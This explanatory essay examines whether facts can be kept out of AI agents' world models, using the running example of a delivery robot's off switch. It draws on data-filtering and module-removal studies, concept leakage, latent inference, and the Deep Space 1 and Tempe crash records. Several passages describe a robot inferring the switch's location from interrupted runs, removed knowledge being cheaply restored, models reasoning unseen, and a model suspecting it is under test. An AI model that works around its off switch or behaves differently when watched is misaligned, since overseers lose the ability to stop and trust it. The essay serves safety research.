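Suppose a robot can choose among several routes that each take 6 minutes. Its estimates of these times are right on average, but each is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate. That estimate averages about 4.5 minutes with 10 routes, 3.5 with 100 and 2.8 with 1,000, but the chosen route still takes 6. The planner tends to pick a route whose time it has underestimated, and the underestimate grows as it compares more routes.

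Model exploitation is a planner's tendency to choose plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. The planner isn't looking for errors, but if a wall is missing from its map, a route through that wall looks very good. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will plan with it. PoE-World, for example, includes hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. In a small experiment, Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed these constraints. The share of *Montezuma's Revenge* test frames that the model predicted correctly fell only from 31% to 30%, but the planner's successes fell from 5 in 9 tries to 2 in 9.

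A related problem arises when engineers test a model in situations that the planner seldom visits. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a board game in which the player with more material left wins if the game reaches its length limit. This tiebreak decides 2.5% of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between competent players. Engineers usually accept a code world model once it predicts every move in a sample of random games, so a model without the tiebreak can pass.

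An agent that planned without the tiebreak was still right about more than 98% of the positions its planner visited. Over 4,800 games against an opponent with the true rules, it won 40.4%, counting draws as half, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true rules. Aguilar Martín gives the expected loss from a rule that the test may miss as

danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, N is the number of games in the test, and the play cost is the drop in the win rate, here 0.091. A test of 20 random games misses the tiebreak 60% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.055. With 100 games, it misses only 8% of the time. But if a rule came up in one random game in a thousand and mattered just as much, a 100-game test would miss it 90% of the time. A person reaching for an off switch could easily be that rare in a robot's test records.

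In simple games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, every program that passed the test was also right in competent play. In games where some programs passed but were wrong in competent play, extra examples didn't help. The language models wrote down the rules they were given and never worked out the missing one, even from records that showed it being applied. Designers who leave a rule out on purpose would welcome this, but it is hard to rely on, since Rodionov's agents receive no rules and work out most of them by experiment.

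Tests can miss a wrong belief even more completely. Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information, and a model whose function for inferring the hidden part was wrong only in a situation that random players almost never reach. The model passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. In another case, a language model wrote a program for a version of tic-tac-toe where players can't see the whole board, without being told what was hidden. The program predicted every move correctly but was right about what a player could see only 2% of the time. The practical lesson is to test a model in the situations the planner will reach, and to test what it implies about the agent's knowledge separately from what it implies about the world.

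The tester can't always know where the planner will go, and attackers make this worse. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found in *False Prophets* that when a world model is used to check an agent's actions, attackers can make it predict wrongly, in some categories 95% of the time.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Models trained separately on the same data tend to agree where the data was plentiful and differ where it was scarce, so comparing their predictions can reveal when a model is in an unfamiliar situation. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues added a set of small predictors to DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, and used the variance of their predictions to measure uncertainty.

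Their method flags a step of an imagined sequence if

uₜ > μₜ + β σₜ

where uₜ is the disagreement at step t, μₜ and σₜ are its usual average and spread that many steps ahead, and β sets how sensitive the alarm is. Comparing each step with its own average matters because predictions always get less certain further into the future. If too large a share of the steps in a sequence are flagged, the agent doesn't learn from that sequence.

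In a simulated highway drive after 100,000 training steps, the agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for plain DreamerV3 and 413 for the best of the other methods. It drove 502 metres, compared with DreamerV3's 391, but its crash severity score was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. If that score adds up over the drive, the two agents did about the same damage per metre, so the method improved the agent's driving without obviously making it safer.

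The figures also don't isolate the filter's effect, because Liu and colleagues use disagreement to guide exploration too. The agent gets extra reward for going where the predictors disagree, since it has the most to learn there. That makes sense in a simulator, but designers would want a car on a real road to slow down or ask for help when its models disagree.

Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If a language model wrote ten programs from the same incomplete rulebook, all ten would probably lack the tiebreak, and their predictions would match. Likewise, if designers have removed the off switch's effect from every copy of the planning model, all the copies will predict no harm from a plan that wrecks the switch.

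## Experiments on whether removed knowledge returns

To test exclusion directly, researchers could give two delivery robots the same readable model, delete the off switch from one copy, and let both robots work for a month. They would then move the real switch to another wall. If the edited robot started avoiding the new wall, it must have been getting information about the switch from somewhere other than its model.

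No experiment described here does this outside a toy world. Holtman's car factory gave its agent a perfect model and only one way to manipulate people. In Aguilar Martín's board game, an agent whose program lacked the tiebreak rule won fewer games, so it evidently wasn't using the rule. But that agent chose its moves by searching a single program, so it had nowhere else to store the rule. Agents that contain a neural network are the harder case. The closest evidence about them comes from research on other problems, using image classifiers and language models that don't plan over an explicit model.

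### Named variables that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier in two parts. The first part gives the image a score for each concept that people have chosen, such as "young". The second part uses those scores to predict a label, such as "male". A readable world model has much the same structure if a neural network fills in its variables from camera images.

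The numbers can carry information unrelated to their names. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that raised its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Researchers call this leakage, and ordinary accuracy tests miss it because it doesn't make the model's predictions worse.

One common measure comes from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). In the form that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the score for one concept is

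leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y) ÷ H(y) − I(c; y) ÷ H(y))

Here y is the label, H(y) is the uncertainty about it in bits, c is the concept's true value, and ĉ is the number the network produces for the concept. Knowing c removes I(c; y) bits of uncertainty about the label, and knowing ĉ removes I(ĉ; y) bits. A positive score means that ĉ gives more information about the label than c does.

Designers could apply this formula to a world model by putting the excluded fact in place of the label. Suppose the supervisor is in the building half the time, as before, and the robot's model has no variable for her. It does have a variable for whether the corridor lights are on, and a network sets it from the camera image. The true state of the lights removes 0.28 of the one bit of uncertainty about her. But suppose the network produces these values:

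| Lights | Coat on her hook | Value of "lights are on" |
|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | 0.9 |
| On | No | 0.8 |
| Off | Yes | 0.2 |
| Off | No | 0.1 |

Each value, when rounded, is right about the lights. The decimals also show whether her coat is there, and the lights and the coat together remove 0.46 bits of uncertainty. The leakage score is therefore 0.46 − 0.28 = 0.18. Someone who read "lights are on: 0.9" would probably take it for a confident reading of the lights.

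*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. It also measured interconcept leakage, the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other.

| Design | How it works | Leakage about the label | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | One number per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | A list of numbers per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
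| Probabilistic bottleneck | A probability distribution per concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | Predicts the label from the image | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two designs with more room to store information about each concept leaked roughly twice as much about the label. The near-zero scores in the last row are misleading, because that design doesn't get its label from its concepts. A robot whose planner ignored its readable model could score just as low, so a low score means little unless editing a variable in the model changes the robot's choices.

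The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the second part of the classifier sees it. In the robot example, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, so the variable no longer carries information about the coat. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised version of the information bottleneck, a more general idea in which a variable should contain everything about its concept and nothing else.

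Such remedies can make the predictions worse if the list of concepts omits something the task requires. Several designs avoid this by giving the second part an extra, unlabelled summary of the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can fall substantially when researchers remove that summary. The third set of variables in Peper and colleagues' self-driving design is a similar opaque channel.

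Measuring leakage is also difficult. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their own measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information. A low score could therefore mean that the classifier missed information that was there.

These results are relevant to any readable model in which a neural network sets the variables. They matter much less for a code world model that stores "corridor A is blocked" as true or false, because a true-or-false value has no decimal places that could carry extra information. Even perfect rounding leaves the 0.28 bits that the lights themselves reveal about the supervisor. Leakage scores count only information beyond what accurate variables reveal, so they can't detect an agent that infers a missing fact from those variables.

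### Training data with a subject taken out

A method called unlearning adjusts a trained language model until it stops answering questions on a subject, but a little further training on that subject usually brings the answers back. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They tried to keep the models from learning anything related to biological weapons, and used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for that knowledge. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. A more selective version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which decided which to keep.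 Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could see all the options together, perhaps because guessing strategies can raise scores on multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

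The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of words), while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore any of the knowledge.

Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of computation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing this safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that suitable text would be the larger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

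A robot that keeps learning on the job can relearn removed knowledge without an attacker retraining it. If the supervisor stops half its runs with the switch, the robot gets new data about the switch every working day. The Wikipedia result is more encouraging for facts that never come up in the robot's work, because learning about other things may not restore them.

Filtering the training data didn't stop the models from using the removed knowledge when they were given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each paired with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a network's processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the text. An agent that can search the internet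 or read a maintenance file could also come across the removed knowledge, so its designers would have to filter what it reads while working as well as its training data.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false biology, which resembles counterfactual replacement. They had a language model rewrite thousands of documents to make the facts wrong, and mixed the results into the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on real questions. The researchers suspect that the rewritten documents didn't form a coherent false picture, and that they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. Inserting a false fact is much easier in a readable model, where the designers can change one entry and check what follows from it.

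### Stronger filters, and what they leave behind

Filtering whole documents misses short passages on a forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology.

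With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With filtering of whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and none that the researchers could detect in other subjects. Filtering also worked better as models got larger, which matters because the models for which filtering is most important are far larger than these.

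But a simple probe could still tell medical from non-medical words using the filtered models' internal activations, almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model's. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the one that had never seen the medical tokens refused twice as often as the unfiltered model. They suggest that it had learned to separate words it was trained on from words it wasn't. This helps with refusals but complicates excluding knowledge, because an agent may be able to tell which subject is missing. An agent rewarded for exploring where its predictions are uncertain, like the simulated driver of Liu and colleagues, might then seek out that subject.

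In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly pushing it towards worse predictions of medical text. At one billion parameters, the model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The model can still learn the medical knowledge, but more slowly.

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein models instead of language models. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The larger models got noticeably worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good as before with other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for $80 or less. The losses were very uneven. Most came from one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had been best at. On some other families, the filtered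 model did almost as well as the unfiltered one, so deleting a category of data doesn't guarantee an equal loss of knowledge across it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators still produced some unsafe images after training only on images that a filter had classed as safe. With filtered photographs from the web, 23.1% of the outputs were unsafe, and later training on safe images alone made generators worse. Filtering might therefore remove a delivery robot's knowledge of where the switch is without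 removing a tendency to get around obstacles, including people who want to stop it.

### Confining a subject to a removable part

Filters miss some documents, and a neural network can learn from each one. Researchers can instead train the network to store what it learns about the subject in a part that they can remove afterwards. The network then has a known place where that knowledge is supposed to be, as a readable model does by design.

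In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved some of its parameters for biology. Articles that a classifier labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. The researchers switched those parameters off while the model trained on articles clearly about other subjects, so it had to learn to work without them. Articles with uncertain labels could change all the parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

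The edited model matched an ordinary model on biology only after training on 92 million tokens of biology text. A model that had gone through unlearning needed only 13 million. Two filtered models needed 85 and 92 million, so deleting the removable part made the knowledge about as hard to restore as filtering did. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

Its main advantage is that it tolerates bad labels. Once the removable part handles most biology, it also tends to absorb biology from unlabelled articles. Shilov and colleagues separately trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to the removable part. Less of it ended up in the rest of the network as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

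In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a network a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch any combination of modules on or off, so one training run can stand in for several models trained on differently filtered data. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

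Roland and colleagues then hid half the labels from an 800-million-parameter model. They scored each method by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance on the removed subjects, so a lower score means better removal. Filtering scored 0.85 and the modules scored 0.60, which is clearly better but still leaves the model with considerable ability on those subjects. They suspect that in small models much of the remaining ability is a general command of language, which no module can remove.

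They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible if a forbidden subject overlaps heavily with a permitted one. That would be a serious problem for the robot, because while Lisp is easy to distinguish from virology, the supervisor affects the lights, the doors and the robot's schedule. A module that contained everything the robot had learned from her would also contain much of what it knew about the building. Designers would still have to test what had ended up in the module, because its contents are no more readable than the rest of the network.

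### Facts assembled from scattered hints

Even a filter that removes every statement of a fact may leave evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could put such evidence together. In one experiment, they replaced a city's name with a code and trained a model only on distances between that city and others. No single distance identified the city, but a city about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid has to be Paris.

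The trained model could identify the unknown city as Paris and use this to answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. In other experiments, models trained on individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

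In Aguilar Martín's experiments, by contrast, the language models never worked out the missing tiebreak. This may be because their rulebook looked complete, whereas Treutlein and colleagues gave their models an obvious blank to fill. If so, models may be less likely to recover a removed fact when designers replace it with something plausible than when they leave a gap, but neither study tested this.

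Newer models can work out much more without showing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Solving these problems isn't the same skill as recovering a censored fact, because a mathematics problem contains all the necessary information in one place. But the results suggest that overseers who read a model's written reasoning will see less of what the model infers.

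Researchers still don't know how often this defeats filters in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter, and how the answer changes as models grow. The Paris experiment used a small dataset constructed so that every example was a clue. In ordinary training data, the clues would be rarer and mixed with a lot of irrelevant text.

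Developers would often like to keep a model from knowing that it is being tested. AISI also reports that, in one evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test.

### Which facts stay out

The removed facts least likely to return were detailed, came from a small share of the data, and had little to do with anything the model still needed. Specialist biology and medicine fit this description, and a door code would fit it even better. Even these facts returned when someone supplied them in the prompt or through enough retraining.

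Facts such as the supervisor's presence are much harder to keep out, because many other observations reflect them. Whether a model is being tested may be the hardest fact to hide, because any difference between the test and ordinary use is a clue, and developers can't list all the differences in advance.

The off switch has some features of each kind. A robot that had never encountered the switch might not learn its location as long as nothing it saw or read revealed it. But the location would stop being an isolated detail once the supervisor started using the switch. Every interrupted run would give the robot evidence of where she had been standing, and a learning system that looked for patterns in its failures could work out which wall the switch was on. Keeping the robot ignorant of the location is therefore most reliable for a switch that people almost never use. For one in daily use,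 the designers would have to use Holtman's method of removing only the switch's effect from the planning model.

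## Records from deployed systems: a spacecraft and self-driving cars

The evidence discussed so far comes from theory, games, simulations and language models. Engineers have also used planners with explicit models to control a spacecraft and cars on public roads, and some of these systems left detailed records. The designers weren't leaving facts out of the models to keep the systems ignorant; if something was missing, someone had overlooked it or thought it unnecessary. The records are good evidence of the harm an omission can do, but not of whether a more capable agent would stay ignorant of something people had deliberately removed.

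### A spacecraft that made its own plans

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for about 35 hours. Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft a list of commands with a time for each. They gave Remote Agent goals instead: spend an hour a day working out the craft's position from pictures of asteroids, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes the three programs that turned these goals into commands.

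The planner chose and scheduled the tasks. In its model, running the engine took 2,416 watts, the spacecraft had to point in a fixed direction throughout, and the engine had to be on standby immediately before and after. The engineers kept such rules separate from the search program, so they could read and change the rules without changing the program. A plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

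The executive carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, sent them, and checked that they had worked.

The third program, Livingstone, estimated the condition of each part of the spacecraft. Its model listed the ways each part could behave, so a valve could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of conditions that agreed with the commands and the sensor readings. Suppose the executive turns on the camera, and the switch's sensor reads "off" although current is flowing. A broken sensor would explain both readings, but a broken switch wouldn't explain the current. Livingstone could then use the same model to recommend a repair.

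Every part could also be in an "unknown failure" condition, which was compatible with any readings. Livingstone could therefore infer that a part had failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

Engineers simulated four failures during the flight, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. When the camera seemed to be stuck on, the planner made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using. Remote Agent also restarted an electronics unit, recognized that a sensor had failed rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to other thrusters when one stuck. The engineers had chosen these failures in advance, so the tests are better evidence that the model worked as intended than that it could handle a surprise.

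The first real surprise came within minutes, when the planner's search took a different course from that of an identical planner on the ground, although conditions were supposed to be the same. The team saw this in the spacecraft's reports of the planner's progress. They later found that the file of target asteroids on board differed from the one on the ground. The planner handled the difference, but the engineers had been wrong about what information it had, because some of it was in a file outside the model they had tested.

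### A fault outside the model

On the second morning, the ion engine kept running when it should have switched off. A timing error in the executive's code had stopped Remote Agent from carrying out its plan. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the error in detail in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

Two parts of the program took turns signalling to each other. One would check whether a new signal had arrived and, if not, sleep until the next one. In flight, a signal arrived between the check and the sleep. The first part missed it and kept waiting, while the second part waited for a reply, so neither could continue. The remedy was to make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

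The fault was in Remote Agent's own code, not in the engine or cameras. The plan called for the engine to stop, but someone who had read every rule in the spacecraft model would have found no mistake that explained why it didn't. Livingstone couldn't diagnose the fault either, because its model covered the spacecraft's hardware and not this code.

More than 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed had also failed to reveal the error. Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had used a model checker, a program that works through every order in which events can happen, to find the same type of error in another part of the executive. They hadn't checked the part that failed, which the developers wrote later. After the flight, Havelund and colleagues found the fault over a weekend without being told where it was.

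The readable plan did help the engineers narrow down the problem. Remote Agent sent a message to Earth for each significant event, such as the start of an activity. Bernard and colleagues report that the team could tell at once from these messages that the program was still running but had stopped executing the plan. They could also rule out a deliberate abort or a single lost command. They then sent the executive simple commands to get more information, and identified the cause by late afternoon.

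JPL went further and said that Remote Agent had provided all the clues, including a list of possible reasons for the fault. That seems generous, because the engineers learned from the messages where to look but still had to find the error in ordinary program code.

Explicit goals also made it easier to resume the experiment. The team designed and tested a new six-hour flight plan overnight, in about 10 hours. They had also written a correction for the timing error, but the spacecraft's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) estimates that the experiment had met 70% of its objectives before the fault. It met the rest on the second flight.

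A different problem arose that day when a message about the engine's state got lost between the spacecraft's ordinary software and Remote Agent. The software didn't resend such messages periodically, so Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was wrong from then on. The error turned out to be harmless, but an engineer who looked up the engine in the model would have found an entry that was clear but false. One of the displays on the ground had a similar weakness. It couldn't handle missing data and sometimes showed the wrong status for the plan.

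Bernard and colleagues conclude that "model validation alone does not suffice", because the programs that use the model must be reliable too. They had concentrated their formal testing on the model, but the fault that stopped the flight was outside it.

The engineers' experience also suggests that editing a readable model is harder than it looks. About 45% of the 233 problem reports on the planner concerned its model. Close to the flight, the engineers had to analyze and retest even small changes, because different parts of the model could rest on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. In some cases they left the model unchanged and made rules to keep the spacecraft out of the problem situation. Designers who deliberately removed a fact from a model would need to do the same retesting, even if they changed only one line.

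Controllers or the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command, which a separate program handled. Unlike the delivery robot with its switch on the wall, Remote Agent could choose only among the activities in its model, such as taking pictures and running the engine. The flight therefore did not test an agent that could discover a way to interfere with being disabled.

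### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and documented in unusual detail how the car's software classified what was in front of it.

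The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the system predicted where objects would go. It first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Most classes had a typical goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The system combined the goal with the object's past positions to predict its path. If that path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or direction.

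Two features of this design mattered in Tempe. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's past positions, so it could no longer determine which way the object had been moving. The system also gave no goal to an object classed as "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was.

The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table follows the system's classifications from then on.

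| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
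| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and the system did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

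Ignoring any delay in processing, a correct prediction when the system first classed her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, would have been early enough for the car to stop. The car was then about 50 metres away. At its speed, it needed about 42 metres to stop, given that the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and took 1.4 seconds to build up to that. By the time the system recognized the emergency, only about 22 metres were left.

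The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, the system assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from someone's recent movement, but only if it had kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In Herzberg's case, the system did not represent crossing there as a possible goal, and it had no record that she was already crossing.

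The missing fact contributed to the crash, but the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the state's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The car also lacked a second check, because Uber's system turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the crash in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. An omission in one model is much less likely to cause a death if a separate system can act on what the first one missed.

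Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is Uber's own estimate, for a crash its engineers had already studied.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but that testing had not been enough to prevent the crash. The car was following its normal route when it met a situation that the model handled badly. This differs from model exploitation, because the planner hadn't searched out a route that looked good due to an error in the model. Someone reading the system's rules could have noticed that it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but only if they had thought to check.

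Remote Agent and Uber's system both had a category for the unknown. Livingstone's unknown failure allowed for any behaviour, whereas Uber's system predicted that an object it classed as "other" would not move. Designers who remove a fact on purpose must also choose what the planner will predict in its place. If they leave out what people are likely to do, so that an agent can't manipulate people, they must still make sure that it expects people to step into its path.

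The investigators could reconstruct all this because the system had recorded its classifications and predictions in terms people understand. The records showed that it had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but repeatedly predicted her movements incorrectly, and that diagnosis led to a specific repair. With only the car's speed and video of the road, the investigators might have concluded that the sensors had failed to detect her in the dark.

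The label "bicycle" in the record shows how the system classified Herzberg, but not which features of the sensor data produced that label. Investigators also depended on Uber to supply the data and play it back.

### Structured representations in current self-driving cars

Today's self-driving cars rely far more on learned networks. In a purely end-to-end design, one network turns camera images into steering commands or a path, with no list of objects in between. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, trains its system end to end but also keeps a readable description of the scene.

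Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three networks. The first combines camera, laser and radar data. The second, a version of Google's Gemini language model trained on driving, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. The third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. The networks pass information to each other as embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. They also produce structured data: objects, their attributes, and a map of how the lanes connect.

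At Waymo, a separate layer of software uses the structured data to check each proposed path before the car follows it. Engineers can also build a simulated scene from objects and generate the matching camera and laser data. In training, the structured data help score the car's driving.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the checking layer non-negotiable. The layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws, and is supposed to block any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It resembles the verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, but Waymo doesn't claim a mathematical proof. The layer is partly AI-based, so it isn't fully readable. It may also repeat some mistakes made by the network that proposes the paths, because that network produces signals for checking them. If the network misses a pedestrian, a check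 that relies on its output could miss the same person.

Waymo also keeps detailed maps, the most traditional kind of readable model. Rodney Brooks objected long ago that an inner copy of the world goes out of date. Waymo says it updates its maps continually and that the car uses them as an input alongside its sensors, which leaves more computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.

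Waymo was describing its own product in these posts, and it had reasons to publish them. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presents the first post as an attempt to build trust after Waymo cars had killed pets. The second appeared as rivals were pursuing end-to-end systems. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who oversees the cars' onboard software, argues that even the largest AI models still make things up and that relying on a single one is risky. He may be right, but Waymo has spent more than 15 years on its approach and would lose much of its lead if a simpler one worked.

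The case for end-to-end driving is that hand-made categories discard information. In Tempe, the software had more than five seconds of data about a moving person but discarded her past positions each time it reclassified her. A network without labels would have no such rule, and might learn from examples that people cross roads in many places. It might still not have braked for Herzberg, since a network can also fail in situations that are rare in its training data.

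Waymo itself says that the many specialized modules the industry relied on in its early days become impossible to maintain at scale, and that larger networks can learn what matters from data "rather than brittle human priors". Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes EMMA, an end-to-end model that Waymo's researchers built on Gemini. EMMA takes in camera images, a command such as "turn left", and a text description of the car's recent movement, and produces the points the car should drive through next. Vanhoucke reports competitive results on two academic benchmarks. Such a model could in principle use anything it can see or read, including things nobody has written a category for. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lanes around it may be clear. A list of obstacles would allow the car to pass, but the language model can signal that it should turn round.

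In December 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo said its cars had over ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The announcement doesn't explain how the company made the comparison. To judge it, readers would need to know at least whether the human drivers were on the same kinds of roads, how Waymo counted crashes, and how many serious ones there were, since small numbers make a ratio unreliable. Even an accurate figure would apply to the whole service, including its sensors, maps, training and choice of streets, so it wouldn't show how much the structured data contribute. To find that out, researchers would have to compare cars with and without the data.

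Waymo's design also makes it harder to remove a fact than Uber's did. Uber's designers had left out a goal, so the system couldn't use it to predict a crossing until an engineer changed the software. Suppose Waymo's engineers wanted their car to drive the same way whether or not the police were watching. They could delete "police car" from the readable list of objects, but the embeddings come from the same sensor data and could still distinguish police cars from others. If that distinction helped the car score better in training, the networks could learn and use it without an entry in the list.
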